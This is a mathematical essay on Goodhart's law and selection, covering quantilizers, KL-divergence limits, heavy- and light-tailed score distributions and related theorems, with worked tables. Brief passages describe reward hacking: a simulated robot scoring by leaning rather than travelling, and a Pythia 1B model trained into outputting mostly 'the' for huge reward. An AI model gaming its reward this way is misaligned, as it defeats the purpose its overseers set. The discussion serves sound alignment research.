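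Taylor proved that no rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. The guarantee is that no non-negative cost will rise more than 1/q-fold in expectation. A rule that meets it cannot make any option more than 1/q times as likely as before, since the entire cost might come from that one option. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this limit by making the best options 1/q times as likely, starting from the top, until their probabilities add up to one. Best-of-n selection meets the same limit with q = 1/n but achieves a lower expected score. The best of a thousand options with standard normal scores averages 3.24, while a random pick from the top thousandth averages 3.37.

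The guarantee lowers the score by an amount that depends on the tail of the score distribution, as the next table shows for standard normal scores and for Pareto scores with α = 3.

| Options kept | Expected cost rises at most | Mean normal score | Mean Pareto score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1-fold | 0 | 1.5 |
| top 10% | 10-fold | 1.75 | 3.2 |
| top 1% | 100-fold | 2.67 | 7.0 |
| top 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 3.37 | 15 |
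| top millionth | 1,000,000-fold | 4.95 | 150 |

If scores are normally distributed, settling for the top 1% instead of the top millionth keeps more than half of the gain and lowers the limit on cost by a factor of 10,000. With Pareto-distributed scores, the same change loses about 95% of the score.

We can calculate the best q if we know a limit, k, on the average hidden cost of options before selection. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of k. A quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. Suppose that scores are normal and k is 0.01 standard deviations. Keeping the top 10% then guarantees an expected true value of at least 1.65 standard deviations. Keeping the top 0.1% guarantees nothing useful, because the expected score is 3.37 but the expected hidden cost could be as high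 as 10. The best guarantee is 1.94, from keeping roughly the top 2.6%.

This reasoning requires a limit on how much *good* the score can overlook. Suppose half of all options have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so that the hidden part averages zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer that keeps the top half loses 100 on every choice. Carey proves that when the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only an unselected draw from the reference distribution has a guarantee. If the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, either an unselected draw or the highest-scoring option has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer has a worse one.

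Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a jumping robot earned points for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel. People's recorded attempts served as the reference distribution, and each quantilizer learned to imitate the highest-scoring attempts. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than a system trained to maximize the misleading score. They did clearly better than plain imitation of all the attempts only on the robot task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The results are weak evidence either way, because each method had only five runs and imitation by a neural network only approximates a draw from the top fraction.

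MIRI names repeated choices as another weakness. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% ten times, each choice becomes at most ten times as likely, but a particular sequence of choices can become 10^10 times as likely. The tenfold limit on expected harm still holds if the total harm is the sum of separate harms from each choice, but not if it comes from the sequence as a whole, as when a series of harmless trades adds up to control of a company. Ranking whole sequences and picking one from the top 10% restores the limit, but for ten independent standard normal scores it lowers the expected total from 17.5 to 5.5.

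### Why heavy tails defeat a limit on KL divergence

The bound σ√(2·KL) goes to zero as the KL divergence does, so a small departure from the reference distribution can shift the mean of a sub-Gaussian feature only slightly. Kwa and colleagues prove that no such limit holds for heavy-tailed features. Their Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any M, and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

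The proof constructs such a distribution. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, scaling up everything above t by one common factor and scaling down everything below. Values above t now contribute at least (c/t)·t = c to the mean, so the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t)·ln(1 / P(X > t)).

For a heavy-tailed X, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the whole expression goes to zero as t increases. Since c can be any number, the mean can rise by any amount.

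The Pareto distribution with α = 3 has a mean of 1.5. If t is a million, an unselected draw exceeds t with probability 10^(−18), and the draws that exceed it average 1.5 million. Increasing that probability to 1 in 15,000 raises the mean by 100 and takes only 0.002 nats. If t is a billion, the same increase in the mean takes three millionths of a nat. For a normal feature, 0.002 nats can shift the mean by at most 0.064 standard deviations.

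Theorem 2 restates the first section's bound on light-tailed quantities and adds that the possible shift goes to zero with the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues' argument uses the way of reaching a given mean with the smallest KL divergence, which is to reweight each value x in proportion to e^(λx) for some λ. Under light tails, this reweighting gives a finite mean when λ is small enough. Under heavy tails, the average of e^(λx) is infinite for every positive λ, so the weights can't be normalized and no such distribution exists. The general inequality used for the sub-Gaussian bound also gives the theorem, because it gives a finite limit whenever E[e^(λX)] is finite for some positive λ.

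Theorem 1 describes outcomes that a limit on KL divergence allows, but selection may not produce them. The construction works only if extreme values are common enough that making them more likely adds little KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues searched for texts that Starling 7B-alpha, a model that rates the answers of language models, would score highly. The best text they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the reference model. Producing it 1% of the time would therefore take 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and would raise the average rating by only about 0.02.

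The n-fold and 1/q limits on a non-negative quantity hold for heavy tails too, because they cap the factor by which any option can become likelier. A limit on KL divergence restricts only the average logarithm of that factor. In the Pareto example with t at a million, draws above the threshold became 67 trillion times as likely. Picking at random from the top half makes no option more than twice as likely. Its KL divergence is 0.69 nats, over 300 times that of the Pareto construction, yet it cannot raise the mean above 3.

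## Sub-objectives when every part has light tails

If V and W both have light tails, selecting for a high total U usually also selects for a high V. In the simplest case, V and W are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of the two has a normal distribution. The expected value of V given U is then a linear function of U, with a slope that depends only on the variances of V and W and their covariance.

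### The normal case

Split V into its mean, a multiple of the amount by which U exceeds its own mean, and a leftover ε:

V = μ_V + β·(U − μ_U) + ε, where β = Cov(V, U) / Var(U).

This value of β makes the leftover uncorrelated with U, because Cov(ε, U) = Cov(V, U) − β·Var(U) = 0. For jointly normal quantities, uncorrelated means independent, so ε averages zero whatever U is, and

E[V | U = u] = μ_V + β·(u − μ_U).

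Since U = V + W, the covariance of V and U is Var(V) + Cov(V, W). If the two parts are independent, β is V's share of the variance of U. Two independent parts with equal variance each contribute half of any excess in the total.

Ten flats are too few for their scores to look normally distributed, but we can still fit the line to them. Quiet has a variance of 6.0 and a covariance of 1.3 with the total, whose variance is 2.69, so the slope β is 0.48. Flat C's total is 3.9 points above average, so the line predicts a quiet score of 7.9. Its actual score is 7, and the gap of 0.9 is well within the leftover's standard deviation of 2.3.

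### The concomitant of the highest score

A ranking by U uses no information about ε, so the winner's leftover is an ordinary draw. To get the winner's expected V, we only have to put the expected maximum into the line. If ρ is the correlation between V and U, and m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, then

expected V of the winner = μ_V + ρ·σ_V·m.

David and Galambos published this formula in 1974. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, restates it together with the variance, σ_V²(1 − ρ²) + σ_V²·ρ²·s², where s is the standard deviation of the maximum. The next table applies both formulas to the best of a million options, with V measured in standard deviations from its mean.

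| Correlation of V and U | Expected V of the winner | Spread of V | Options in a million above that V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 340 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 7,500 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 500,000 |
| −0.7 | −3.4 | 0.7 | nearly all |

Two independent, equally variable parts produce a correlation of about 0.7. With zero correlation, the winner's V is distributed like that of any other option, however long the search. With a negative correlation, a longer search makes the winner's V worse.

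A negative correlation between V and U requires Cov(V, W) to be below −Var(V), so W must vary more than V and tend to fall as V rises. Changing the weights can make the correlation negative. If the tenant counts price double, the covariance of quiet with the total falls from 1.3 to −3.4. If a million flats had normally distributed ratings with no ceiling and the same means, variances and covariance as the ten, the winner's expected quiet would be 9.9 points with equal weights. With price counted double, it would be 1.1, far below the average of 6. Choosing for quiet alone would give 17.9.

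As the search grows, the winner's average V moves away from the mean of V across all options in proportion to m, while the spread of the winner's V approaches σ_V·√(1 − ρ²). The prediction therefore slowly becomes more precise relative to the expected gain. With a correlation of 0.7, the spread is 33% of that gain for a thousand options, 22% for a million and 17% for a billion.

Pham uses this behaviour to build a search method for recommender systems. The method represents the user and each item as lists of numbers, and scores each list along many random directions. Along the direction where the user scores highest, an item's expected score is proportional to m times how well the item matches the user. The random error does not grow with m, so a few of the most extreme directions are enough to rank the items.

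### Why the tails come apart

With a correlation of 0.7, the option that is best on U is also the best of the million on V only about 3% of the time. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) gives everyday examples. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves are very good but not the best of their time, and thousands of American men are taller than the average professional basketball player but don't play professionally. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* describes a group in which the person with the strongest arm has one of the strongest grips, but a couple of people have clearly stronger ones.

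Lewis explains these cases using only the shape of the scatter plot. The points of a normal distribution fill an ellipse, which has no sharp corner where both quantities are at their highest. At the ellipse's furthest point in the direction of U, r standard deviations out, V is only ρ·r, while V reaches r elsewhere on the curve. A hidden trade-off, such as very tall players being less agile, could also explain each case. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common but finds it implausible that every pair of correlated traits has one.

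Lewis also gives a toy model in which wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normally distributed and equally important. Suppose that ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 are three above. The most conscientious of the ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 is on average 3.0 above, for a total of 6.0. Among the some 7,000 people who are two standard deviations above average in intelligence, the highest total is only about 5.8. The richest person is therefore likely to be around three standard deviations above average on both traits, but not the most extreme on either.

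An R-square of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.71, so someone four standard deviations above the mean on one measure has an expected value of 2.8 standard deviations above it on the other. Lewis mistakenly gives two, which is the figure for a correlation of 0.5, or an R-square of 0.25.

When W is error, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the effect *regressional Goodhart*, meaning that selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. They consider it the most basic of their four kinds of Goodhart effect and the only one that cannot be avoided without an exact measure. They add that the goal is still higher than it would have been without selection. Someone who knows the variances can correct for the effect by shrinking the winning estimate towards the average, though no correction is needed when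 W is something the chooser wants.

Lewis concludes that some other charity is probably better than the one with the best estimate, but because nobody knows which, the one with the best estimate is still the best bet.

### Efron's theorem

The straight line comes from the normal distribution, but its upward direction holds more generally. A density is *log-concave* if its logarithm is concave, meaning the logarithm's curve never bends upwards. Normal, exponential, uniform and logistic densities are all log-concave, and every log-concave distribution is light-tailed.

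Bradley Efron proved in 1965 that if V and W are independent and both have log-concave densities, E[V | U = u] never falls as u rises. The same holds for the average of any quantity that increases with both V and W. *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) gives the theorem for any number of independent parts and notes that it also covers whole-number scores with the corresponding property. Saumard and Wellner (2017), in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on $\mathbb{R}^2$*, show that the statement about averages is equivalent to saying that, for every v, the chance that V exceeds v never falls as the total rises, and likewise for W.

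For V alone, a short argument is enough. Given U = u, the density of V at v is proportional to f_V(v)·f_W(u − v), where f_V and f_W are the densities of the parts. Raising the total from u to u′ multiplies this density by a factor proportional to

f_W(u′ − v) / f_W(u − v).

If the remainder's density, f_W, is log-concave, this ratio never decreases as v increases, so a higher total shifts probability towards higher values of V. Expected V therefore does not fall as the total rises, whatever the shape of V's own distribution.

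If the parts have light tails but are not all log-concave, choosing from more options can lower the winner's expected V. Suppose V is standard normal and W is a bonus of 10 points that each option has a one in a hundred chance of receiving. An option with a total of 3 almost certainly has no bonus and a V of 3, while an option with a total of 10 almost certainly has the bonus and a V of 0. The winner's expected V is 1.4 with ten options but only 1.1 with a hundred, because some option with an ordinary V has usually received the bonus and wins. With ten thousand options, about a hundred have the bonus and the winner is the one among them with the highest V, so the expected V rises to 2.5.

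Even where expected V never falls as the total rises, it can stop rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example where V is uniform between 0 and 1 and W is exponential with rate μ. Once the total exceeds 1, the density of V is proportional to e^(μv) and no longer depends on the total. Expected V then stays at 0.58 if W has mean 1, barely above its average of 0.5 before selection, and at 0.90 if W has mean 0.1. They describe the total as having literally ceased to be a good measure at that point, although pushing it higher does not lower expected V.

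### How the parts share an extreme total

How much of an extreme total comes from V depends on the tails of both parts. This share can be calculated with *exponential tilting*, the same reweighting in proportion to e^(λx) that gave the limits on KL divergence. A positive λ shifts a distribution towards higher values.

Tilting V and W by the same λ multiplies their joint density by e^(λv)·e^(λw) = e^(λu). This factor depends only on the total u, so tilting doesn't change the distribution of V given U = u. If we choose λ so that the tilted means add up to u, a total that was extreme under the original distribution is average under the tilted one. When the total is average, the parts are usually near their own means, so V is roughly its tilted mean.

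For a normal part with variance σ², tilting raises the mean by λσ² and leaves the variance unchanged. Normal parts therefore share the excess in proportion to their variances, as the regression line showed. Remainders with other distributions lead to different splits. In the next table, V is standard normal and independent of W.

| Distribution of W | Expected V at a total of 10 | Expected V at a total of 100 |
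|---|---|---|
| normal, standard deviation 1 | 5 | 50 |
| density proportional to e^(−\|w\|^1.5) | 3.8 | 13.9 |
| exponential, mean 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the middle row, V grows without limit but its share of the total shrinks, since V increases only like the square root of W. In the last row, V levels off at one standard deviation above average. The mean of the exponential would become infinite at a tilt of λ = 1, so λ and the tilted mean of V both stay below 1. Each extra point of W divides the probability by e, whereas each extra point of V divides it by a larger factor than the one before, so beyond a certain total all further improvement comes from W.

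V's share of the total can also vary widely around its expected value. If V and W are both exponential with mean 1, the density of V given a total of u is proportional to e^(−v)·e^(−(u−v)) = e^(−u), which does not depend on v, so every split of the total is equally likely. The best of a million such options has an expected total of 17.3, so its expected V is about 8.7, with a standard deviation of 5.1. A larger search does not make V easier to predict in relative terms, because the standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to the mean.

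### Selection without limit

Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about when expected V grows without bound. Both require V and W to be independent, which the researchers think is not true of real reward models.

Their Theorem 6 concerns threshold selection. It requires V to have a finite mean and no upper limit, and the tail of W to satisfy

P(W > t + 1) / P(W > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then E[V | U > t] goes to infinity as t does. Normal remainders meet the condition, but exponential ones do not, because their ratio is a constant below 1. V may have any tail, light or heavy.

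The proof compares options whose V is below some level c with options whose V is above c + 1. To reach the threshold t, an option in the first group needs a W above t − c, while a W of t − c − 1 is enough in the second. Under the condition on W, the probability that W exceeds t − c becomes a vanishing fraction of the probability that it exceeds t − c − 1 as t rises. Options with V below c therefore become a vanishing share of those above the threshold, for any c.

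V must be unbounded because an average cannot exceed the highest possible value. If the quietness scale stops at ten and W is normal, the expected quietness approaches ten rather than growing without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n selection with up to 65,536 options, where V was normal with standard deviation 2 and the error was an independent normal with standard deviation 1. The selected option's V rose throughout as n increased. The concomitant formula gives a value of about 7.7 for the largest n.

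Theorem 4 concerns a chooser who can pick any distribution over the options but pays a penalty for moving away from the reference distribution. The chooser maximizes

(mean of U) − KL/λ,

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. This is a standard way to train language models against a learned reward. The theorem says that if V and W are independent and light-tailed, V is unbounded and U has a continuous distribution, expected V goes to infinity as the penalty goes to zero.

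Tilting gives a direct proof. The best distribution reweights each option in proportion to e^(λU), which is the case of equality in the general inequality between KL divergence and mean shift. Because e^(λU) = e^(λV)·e^(λW) and the parts are independent, the reweighting tilts V and W separately. The resulting distribution of V is V tilted by λ, so for a given penalty the error W does not affect the V that the chooser obtains. As λ increases, the mean of V rises towards the upper limit of V, or to infinity if there is none.

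The argument requires the average of e^(λU) to be finite for every λ, which light tails don't guarantee. If W is exponential with mean 1, no best distribution exists when λ is 1 or more, because the chooser can make the objective as large as desired by shifting W. When λ is below 1, the average of a standard normal V never exceeds 1. So Theorem 4 seems to need tails that fall faster than every exponential, a condition much like the one in Theorem 6.

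In the normal case, we can also express the rise in V in terms of KL divergence. Tilting by λ raises V by λσ_V², with a KL divergence of λ²σ_U²/2, so the rise in V is ρ·σ_V·√(2·KL). This is the concomitant formula with √(2·KL) in place of the expected maximum.

### Vanishing correlation and rising V

For normal V and W, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in their Theorem 2 that the correlation between the score U and the sub-objective V among the top share α of options tends to zero as α does. They call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law because the correlation falls extremely slowly. At first sight, such a weak relation among the best options seems inconsistent with the finding above that stricter selection keeps improving V.

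The slope β stays constant, but the range of scores among the remaining options shrinks. The next table shows this shrinkage for a correlation of 0.7 in the whole population, with U and V in standard deviations.

| Options kept | Expected V | Standard deviation of U | Correlation of U and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| top half | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| top 1% | 1.87 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
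| top millionth | 3.46 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| top trillionth | 5.02 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Normally distributed scores above a high threshold t mostly lie within about 1/t of it, while the leftover ε varies as much as it does among all the options. Differences in V among the options above the threshold are therefore nearly all due to ε, and the correlation between U and V is low. But a one-point increase in U still raises expected V by as much as before, so raising the threshold by one point raises expected V by nearly the same amount however high the threshold is.

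A low correlation among the finalists means that it matters little which of them the chooser takes, but it is not a reason to select less strictly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that Goodhart's law does not hold as long as α stays above roughly e^(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of W divided by that of V. With a correlation of 0.7, this would mean keeping the top 62%, whose expected V is 0.43. Someone who wants a high V would do far better with the top 1%. Their plot for the normal case shows the expected goal rising steadily as the selection gets stricter.

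Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the result to normal parts that are correlated with each other, and call the combination of vanishing correlation and growing V *benign*. They show that for a high threshold t, with both means at zero,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t·(Var(V) + Cov(V, W)) / Var(U).

The fraction is again the slope β. Only its numerator, Cov(V, U), can be negative, so expected V grows whenever Cov(V, U) is positive. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V has a larger variance than W, which is sufficient for growth but not necessary. Saumard and Wellner extend Efron's theorem to dependent parts, and for jointly normal parts their condition on V reduces to Var(V) + Cov(V, W) ≥ 0, which is the same as Cov(V, U) ≥ 0.

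For example, let V have variance 1 and W variance 4. If they are independent, β is 0.2, and the best of a million options has an expected V of 2.2 even though W varies far more. If their covariance is −1.5, β is −0.25, and the expected V is −1.7. As the number of options grows, the correlation between V and V + W among the top options tends to zero in both cases. It stays positive in the first case, where the expected V of the best option rises without limit, and negative in the second, where the expected V falls without limit.

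Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that a negative covariance between the parts raises expected V and a positive one lowers it. Under their assumption about the variances, this is right for a fixed threshold. But a negative covariance also makes high totals rarer, so for a fixed number of options it usually lowers expected V, and a positive one raises it. For example, suppose V has variance 2 and W has variance 1. As the covariance rises from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, each extra point of total adds less to expected V (0.75, 0.67 and 0.63 points), but the expected V of the best of a million options rises from 5.2 to 5.6 to 6.1.

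## Sub-objectives when some part has heavy tails

If W has a heavy tail and V a light one, the winner's expected V rises at first as options are added, then falls back towards the average of an unselected option. If V has the heavier tail, its expected value in the winner keeps rising. If the two tails are equally heavy, the winner's V is either enormous or ordinary.

### One large component

When several independent subexponential parts add up to a very large total, one part nearly always supplies almost all of it and the others have ordinary values. Probabilists call this the principle of a single big jump. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* applies it to models of ruin, in which ruin comes from one large shock rather than a build-up of small ones.

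If two parts each follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3 and a minimum of 1, only about one in 600,000 totals above 1,000 contains at least 100 from each part. If the two parts are exponential instead, every split of the total is equally likely, so each part supplies at least a tenth of the total in 80% of cases. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) compares simulated sums of power-law quantities with their largest terms and finds the single big jump principle a reliable approximation even for sums not far above the most common ones.

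*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows the contrast by drawing contours of equal probability density, with V on one axis and W on the other. All options with a given total lie on a straight diagonal. If the parts are normal with equal variances, the contours are circles, which bend outward, and the density along the diagonal is greatest at the even split. If the parts are exponential, the contours are straight diagonals too. If the tails are heavier than that, the contours bend inward, and the density is greatest at the ends of the diagonal, where one part supplies the whole total.

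For example, if both parts have a density proportional to e^(−√x), a total of 100 that comes from one part alone has a density proportional to e^(−10). An even split has a density proportional to e^(−14.1), which is 63 times lower. For a total of 400, the density of an even split is almost 4,000 times lower.

Which way the contours bend depends on whether the logarithm of the density is concave or convex, which is not quite the same as whether the tails are light or heavy. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) points out that researchers have no agreed definition of the single big jump, and shows that one large part can dominate a sum even when the tails are not heavy. For example, a density proportional to e^(−x)/(1 + x)³ has a lighter tail than an exponential, but its contours bend inward. For a total of 100, the density is about 17,000 times as high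 when one part supplies the whole total as when the two parts are equal. When the total is very large, the smaller part averages about 1 in this example, compared with 0.35 in an unselected option, whereas with heavy tails it goes back to its unselected average.

### When the remainder has the heavier tail

Kwa and colleagues turn this last fact into a theorem about threshold selection, their Theorem 5. It has four conditions:

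- V and W are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- W is subexponential.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of W by more than a factor of t. That is, for some p > 1, t^p·P(V > t) / P(W > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then E[V | U > t] tends to E[V], the average for an unselected option. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, because selection has not improved V. The name suits the case where W is error, but W can also be something the chooser values. If V is quietness and W is low price, a tenant who wants both would end up with an extremely cheap flat of average quietness, and might be very happy with it.

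The proof looks at what selection does to the distribution of V. An option with V = v passes the threshold if W exceeds t − v, so selection multiplies the density of V at v by a factor proportional to

P(W > t − v) / P(W > t).

If this factor is close to 1 wherever V usually lies, selection leaves V almost unchanged. Suppose W is Pareto with α = 3 and a minimum of 1, and the threshold is 100. An option with V = 3 is then only 10% more likely to pass than one with V = 0. If W is standard normal and the threshold is 10, the same difference in V makes an option about 170 billion times more likely to pass.

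To cover the unusual values of V as well, Kwa and colleagues choose a distance h that grows slowly with t and split the options into four groups.

1. If V is below −h, the option was rare to begin with, and selection makes it rarer.
2. If V is between −h and h, the factor is close to 1, because the tail of W is nearly flat over such a short distance.
3. If V is between h and t − h, both parts have to be fairly large for the option to pass, and for subexponential tails that is far less likely than a large W alone.
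4. If V is above t − h, V reaches the threshold almost unaided. The share of such options is roughly P(V > t)/P(W > t), but each of them adds about t to the average.

The last condition has a factor of t because of the fourth group. The share of selected options that have a huge V must fall to zero, and it must fall faster than their V grows.

Independence also means that selection never lowers expected V below its unselected average. P(W > t − v) never decreases as v increases, so selection never shifts V towards lower values. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets this as an exercise. The result holds whatever the tails are, and for best-of-n selection too.

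### The rise and fall of expected V

The theorem describes only the limit. Before that, selection can do V a lot of good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a case that gives exact figures, in which V is uniform between 0 and 1 and W has a Pareto distribution. With α = 3, their formulas reduce to

E[V | U > t] = t / (2t − 1)

once t is at least 1 plus the minimum of W. This falls steadily towards one half, the unselected average. For lower thresholds the formula is longer and expected V mostly rises. In the next table, W has a minimum of 0.161, which makes the correlation between U and V 0.9 across all options.

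| Options kept | Expected V | Correlation of U and V among them |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| top 49% | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| top 25% | 0.85 | about 0 |
| top 12% | 0.89 | −0.25 |
| top 1% | 0.77 | −0.18 |
| top 0.1% | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| top millionth | 0.52 | −0.01 |

As selection tightens to about the top 12%, a higher total mostly means a higher V. Beyond that point V can rise little further, so further gains in the total have to come from W. The options with an exceptional W are nearly a random sample with respect to V, and they gradually replace the options with a high V and an ordinary W.

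V doesn't need an upper limit for this to happen. Kwa and colleagues also ran their best-of-n simulations with heavy-tailed errors, drawing V from either a normal distribution or a Student t-distribution, which is bell-shaped with power-law tails. When the error was lognormal or t-distributed, the winner's V rose and then declined in all six combinations. The decline began at around 100 to 1,000 options in five of them, and only near the largest searches they ran in the sixth. When the error came from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, the winner's V never rose clearly above average. Each setting had only 100 trials, which is few for heavy-tailed quantities, but the pattern agrees with the theory.

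The same researchers saw a similar result when they trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, on a reward to which they had added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later, its answers were mostly "the", and its reward exceeded a billion. This is more an illustration than a test of the theorem, because the error was clearly not independent of quality.

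Capping the score can keep expected V near its peak. Suppose the chooser in the table records every total above 1.12 as 1.12 and breaks ties at random. However many options she then looks at, she ends up with a random member of the top 12%, and expected V stays at 0.89. To set the cap well, she needs to know a good deal about both distributions. A cap also does harm if the heavy tail belongs to something she wants. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program. Clipping the profits it is rewarded for removes the incentive to pursue very large gains and avoid very large losses, which matter most.

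El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried a lognormal W with a uniform V. They could not solve this case analytically, but their computations suggested that expected V rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. The second rise looks like a rounding error. The logarithm of a lognormal density changes from concave to convex only once, so expected V should rise once and fall once, and by the theorem of Kwa and colleagues it must end at one half. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed tiny tail probabilities by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. At high thresholds the subtraction wrongly gives zero for all but the largest values of V, which pushes the computed average up. They warn that their results were sometimes noisy.

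### Correlation among the selected options

El-Mhamdi and Hoang judge a measure by the correlation between U and V among the options that remain after selection. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation falls to zero, meaning that further selection is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, meaning that further selection does harm. Which applies depends on how far a typical W exceeds what the option needed to pass.

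Their Theorem 1 covers exponential error with a uniform V, where expected V levels off. When the threshold is above 1, every option needs some positive W to pass. An exponential quantity that exceeds a level does so by the same average amount whatever the level, so passing options with a low V overshoot the threshold by as much on average as those with a high V. The correlation is therefore exactly zero at every threshold above 1. The plateau begins at the top 63% of options if W has mean 1, and at the top 10% if W has mean 0.1.

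Under power-law error, options that need a larger error to pass the threshold also exceed it by more on average. A Pareto quantity with α = 3 that exceeds x does so by x/2 on average. Suppose the threshold for the total, V + W, is 10. An option with V = 0 needs a W of at least 10, and those that pass have an average W of 15 and an average total of 15. An option with V = 1 needs a W of only 9, and those that pass have an average W of 13.5 and an average total of 14.5. So among the options that pass, V and the total are negatively correlated.

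Theorem 3 gives the size of this effect for very strict selection. If ε is the standard deviation of W divided by that of V, the correlation among the top share q of options is approximately

−q^(1/α) / ((α − 1)·ε).

(The published formula has an extra √12 in the denominator because of an error involving the variance of a uniform quantity, which is 1/12.) The correlation approaches zero from below as q shrinks, but expected V keeps falling, as the last rows of the table show. The correlation weakens because the totals of the selected options become so spread out that differences in V explain very little of the variation among them.

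### Testing the 0.99995 rule

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the share of options kept should be no smaller than about ε. For independent parts, ε equals √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between U and V across all options. Under this rule, the chooser would keep at least the top 48% with a correlation of 0.9, and at least the top 14% with 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few measures could reach.

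The rule rests on their Theorem 4, which assumes that V is uniform, that W is independent of V and has a power-law tail, and that ε is very small. Under these assumptions, the rule does fairly well by its own criterion. With α = 3 and a correlation of 0.99995, the correlation among the selected options turns negative at almost exactly the top 1%. With a correlation of 0.9, where ε is no longer small, it turns negative at about the top 25%.

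But the criterion seems wrong for someone who wants a high V. Raising the threshold slightly removes the options just above it, which increases expected V if their average V is below that of the remaining options. The correlation gives great weight to the few options with enormous totals, so it can turn negative while stricter selection still increases expected V. In the table, expected V keeps rising from the top 25% to the top 12%. Even the top 1%, far past the peak, has an expected V of 0.77, slightly above the 0.74 for the top 49%, which the rule recommends.

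With a correlation of 0.99995, expected V peaks at 0.997 for about the top 0.3% and is still 0.89 for the top millionth. A correlation of 0.9994 is enough to put the peak at the top 1%.

The rule fails altogether if the assumptions about the tails are wrong. When both parts are normal, stronger selection never lowers the expected V. If V has a correlation of 0.9 with the score used for selection, the top 1% of options have an average V 2.4 standard deviations above the overall average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave both parts power-law tails and found that the tail of V matters as well as that of W. They plot a case with a tail index of 6 for V and 2.5 for W, and a stated ε of 1/256, or 2^(−8). In that case, selection becomes harmful only when the selected share falls to about 2^(−22), or one option in four million.

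Even that figure is probably too pessimistic for the stated ε. The paper's formula for the scale of W has a ratio upside down, and an onset near 2^(−22) fits a W whose standard deviation is about one seventh of V's. If that fraction were really 1/256, expected V would peak at around 2^(−43), or one option in nine trillion.

### When both parts have heavy tails

If both parts are heavy-tailed, an extreme total almost certainly has only one large part. The chance that this part is V depends on how P(V > t) compares with P(W > t) as t rises.

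Suppose both parts are Pareto with the same tail index of 3, and W has twice the scale of V. Then W is 2³ = 8 times as likely as V to exceed any high level, so V is the large part one time in nine, no matter how extreme the total is. *The principle of a single big jump* generalizes this to independent parts whose tails differ by constant factors.

Expected V then grows without limit, in proportion to the total. If V has a minimum of 1, the best of a million options has an expected V of about 33, compared with 1.5 for an unselected option. But this mean is almost useless for forecasting a single search, because hardly any search produces a V near 33. In eight searches out of nine, V averages about 1.5, and in the other it is typically in the hundreds. Stricter selection makes a V near the mean even rarer. For totals above 1,000, expected V is 168, and the chance that V is within a factor of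 two of that figure is about two in a million.

A difference in scale affects *stretched exponential* tails very differently. These tails fall like e^(−x^c) with c between 0 and 1, so they are subexponential but lighter than any power law. Suppose P(V > t) = e^(−√t) and W again has twice the scale, so P(W > t) = e^(−√(t/2)). The next table compares the two cases.

| Threshold t | Options with W above t for each with V above t: Pareto | The same: stretched exponential |
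|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 8 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 10,500 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 trillion |

With stretched exponentials, the odds against V being the large part increase without limit, and faster than any power of t. This case meets all four conditions of the theorem by Kwa and colleagues, so expected V rises and then returns to its unselected average, even though the tails of V and W have exactly the same shape. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a case of this kind, in which the same selection gets only half as far for V as for W. With equal scales, V would be the large part half the time. A modest error in estimating the scales, harmless if the tails are Pareto, can therefore determine whether V gets half of the benefit of extreme selection or none of it.

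For Pareto parts with different tail indices, the theorem requires the index of V to exceed that of W by more than 1. If the difference is smaller, expected V keeps growing with the threshold even though nearly every selected option has an ordinary V. Suppose V has an index of 3 and W has an index of 2.5, both with a minimum of 1. At a threshold of a million, V is the large part in only one selected option in a thousand, but it averages 1.5 million in those options, so expected V is about 1,500.

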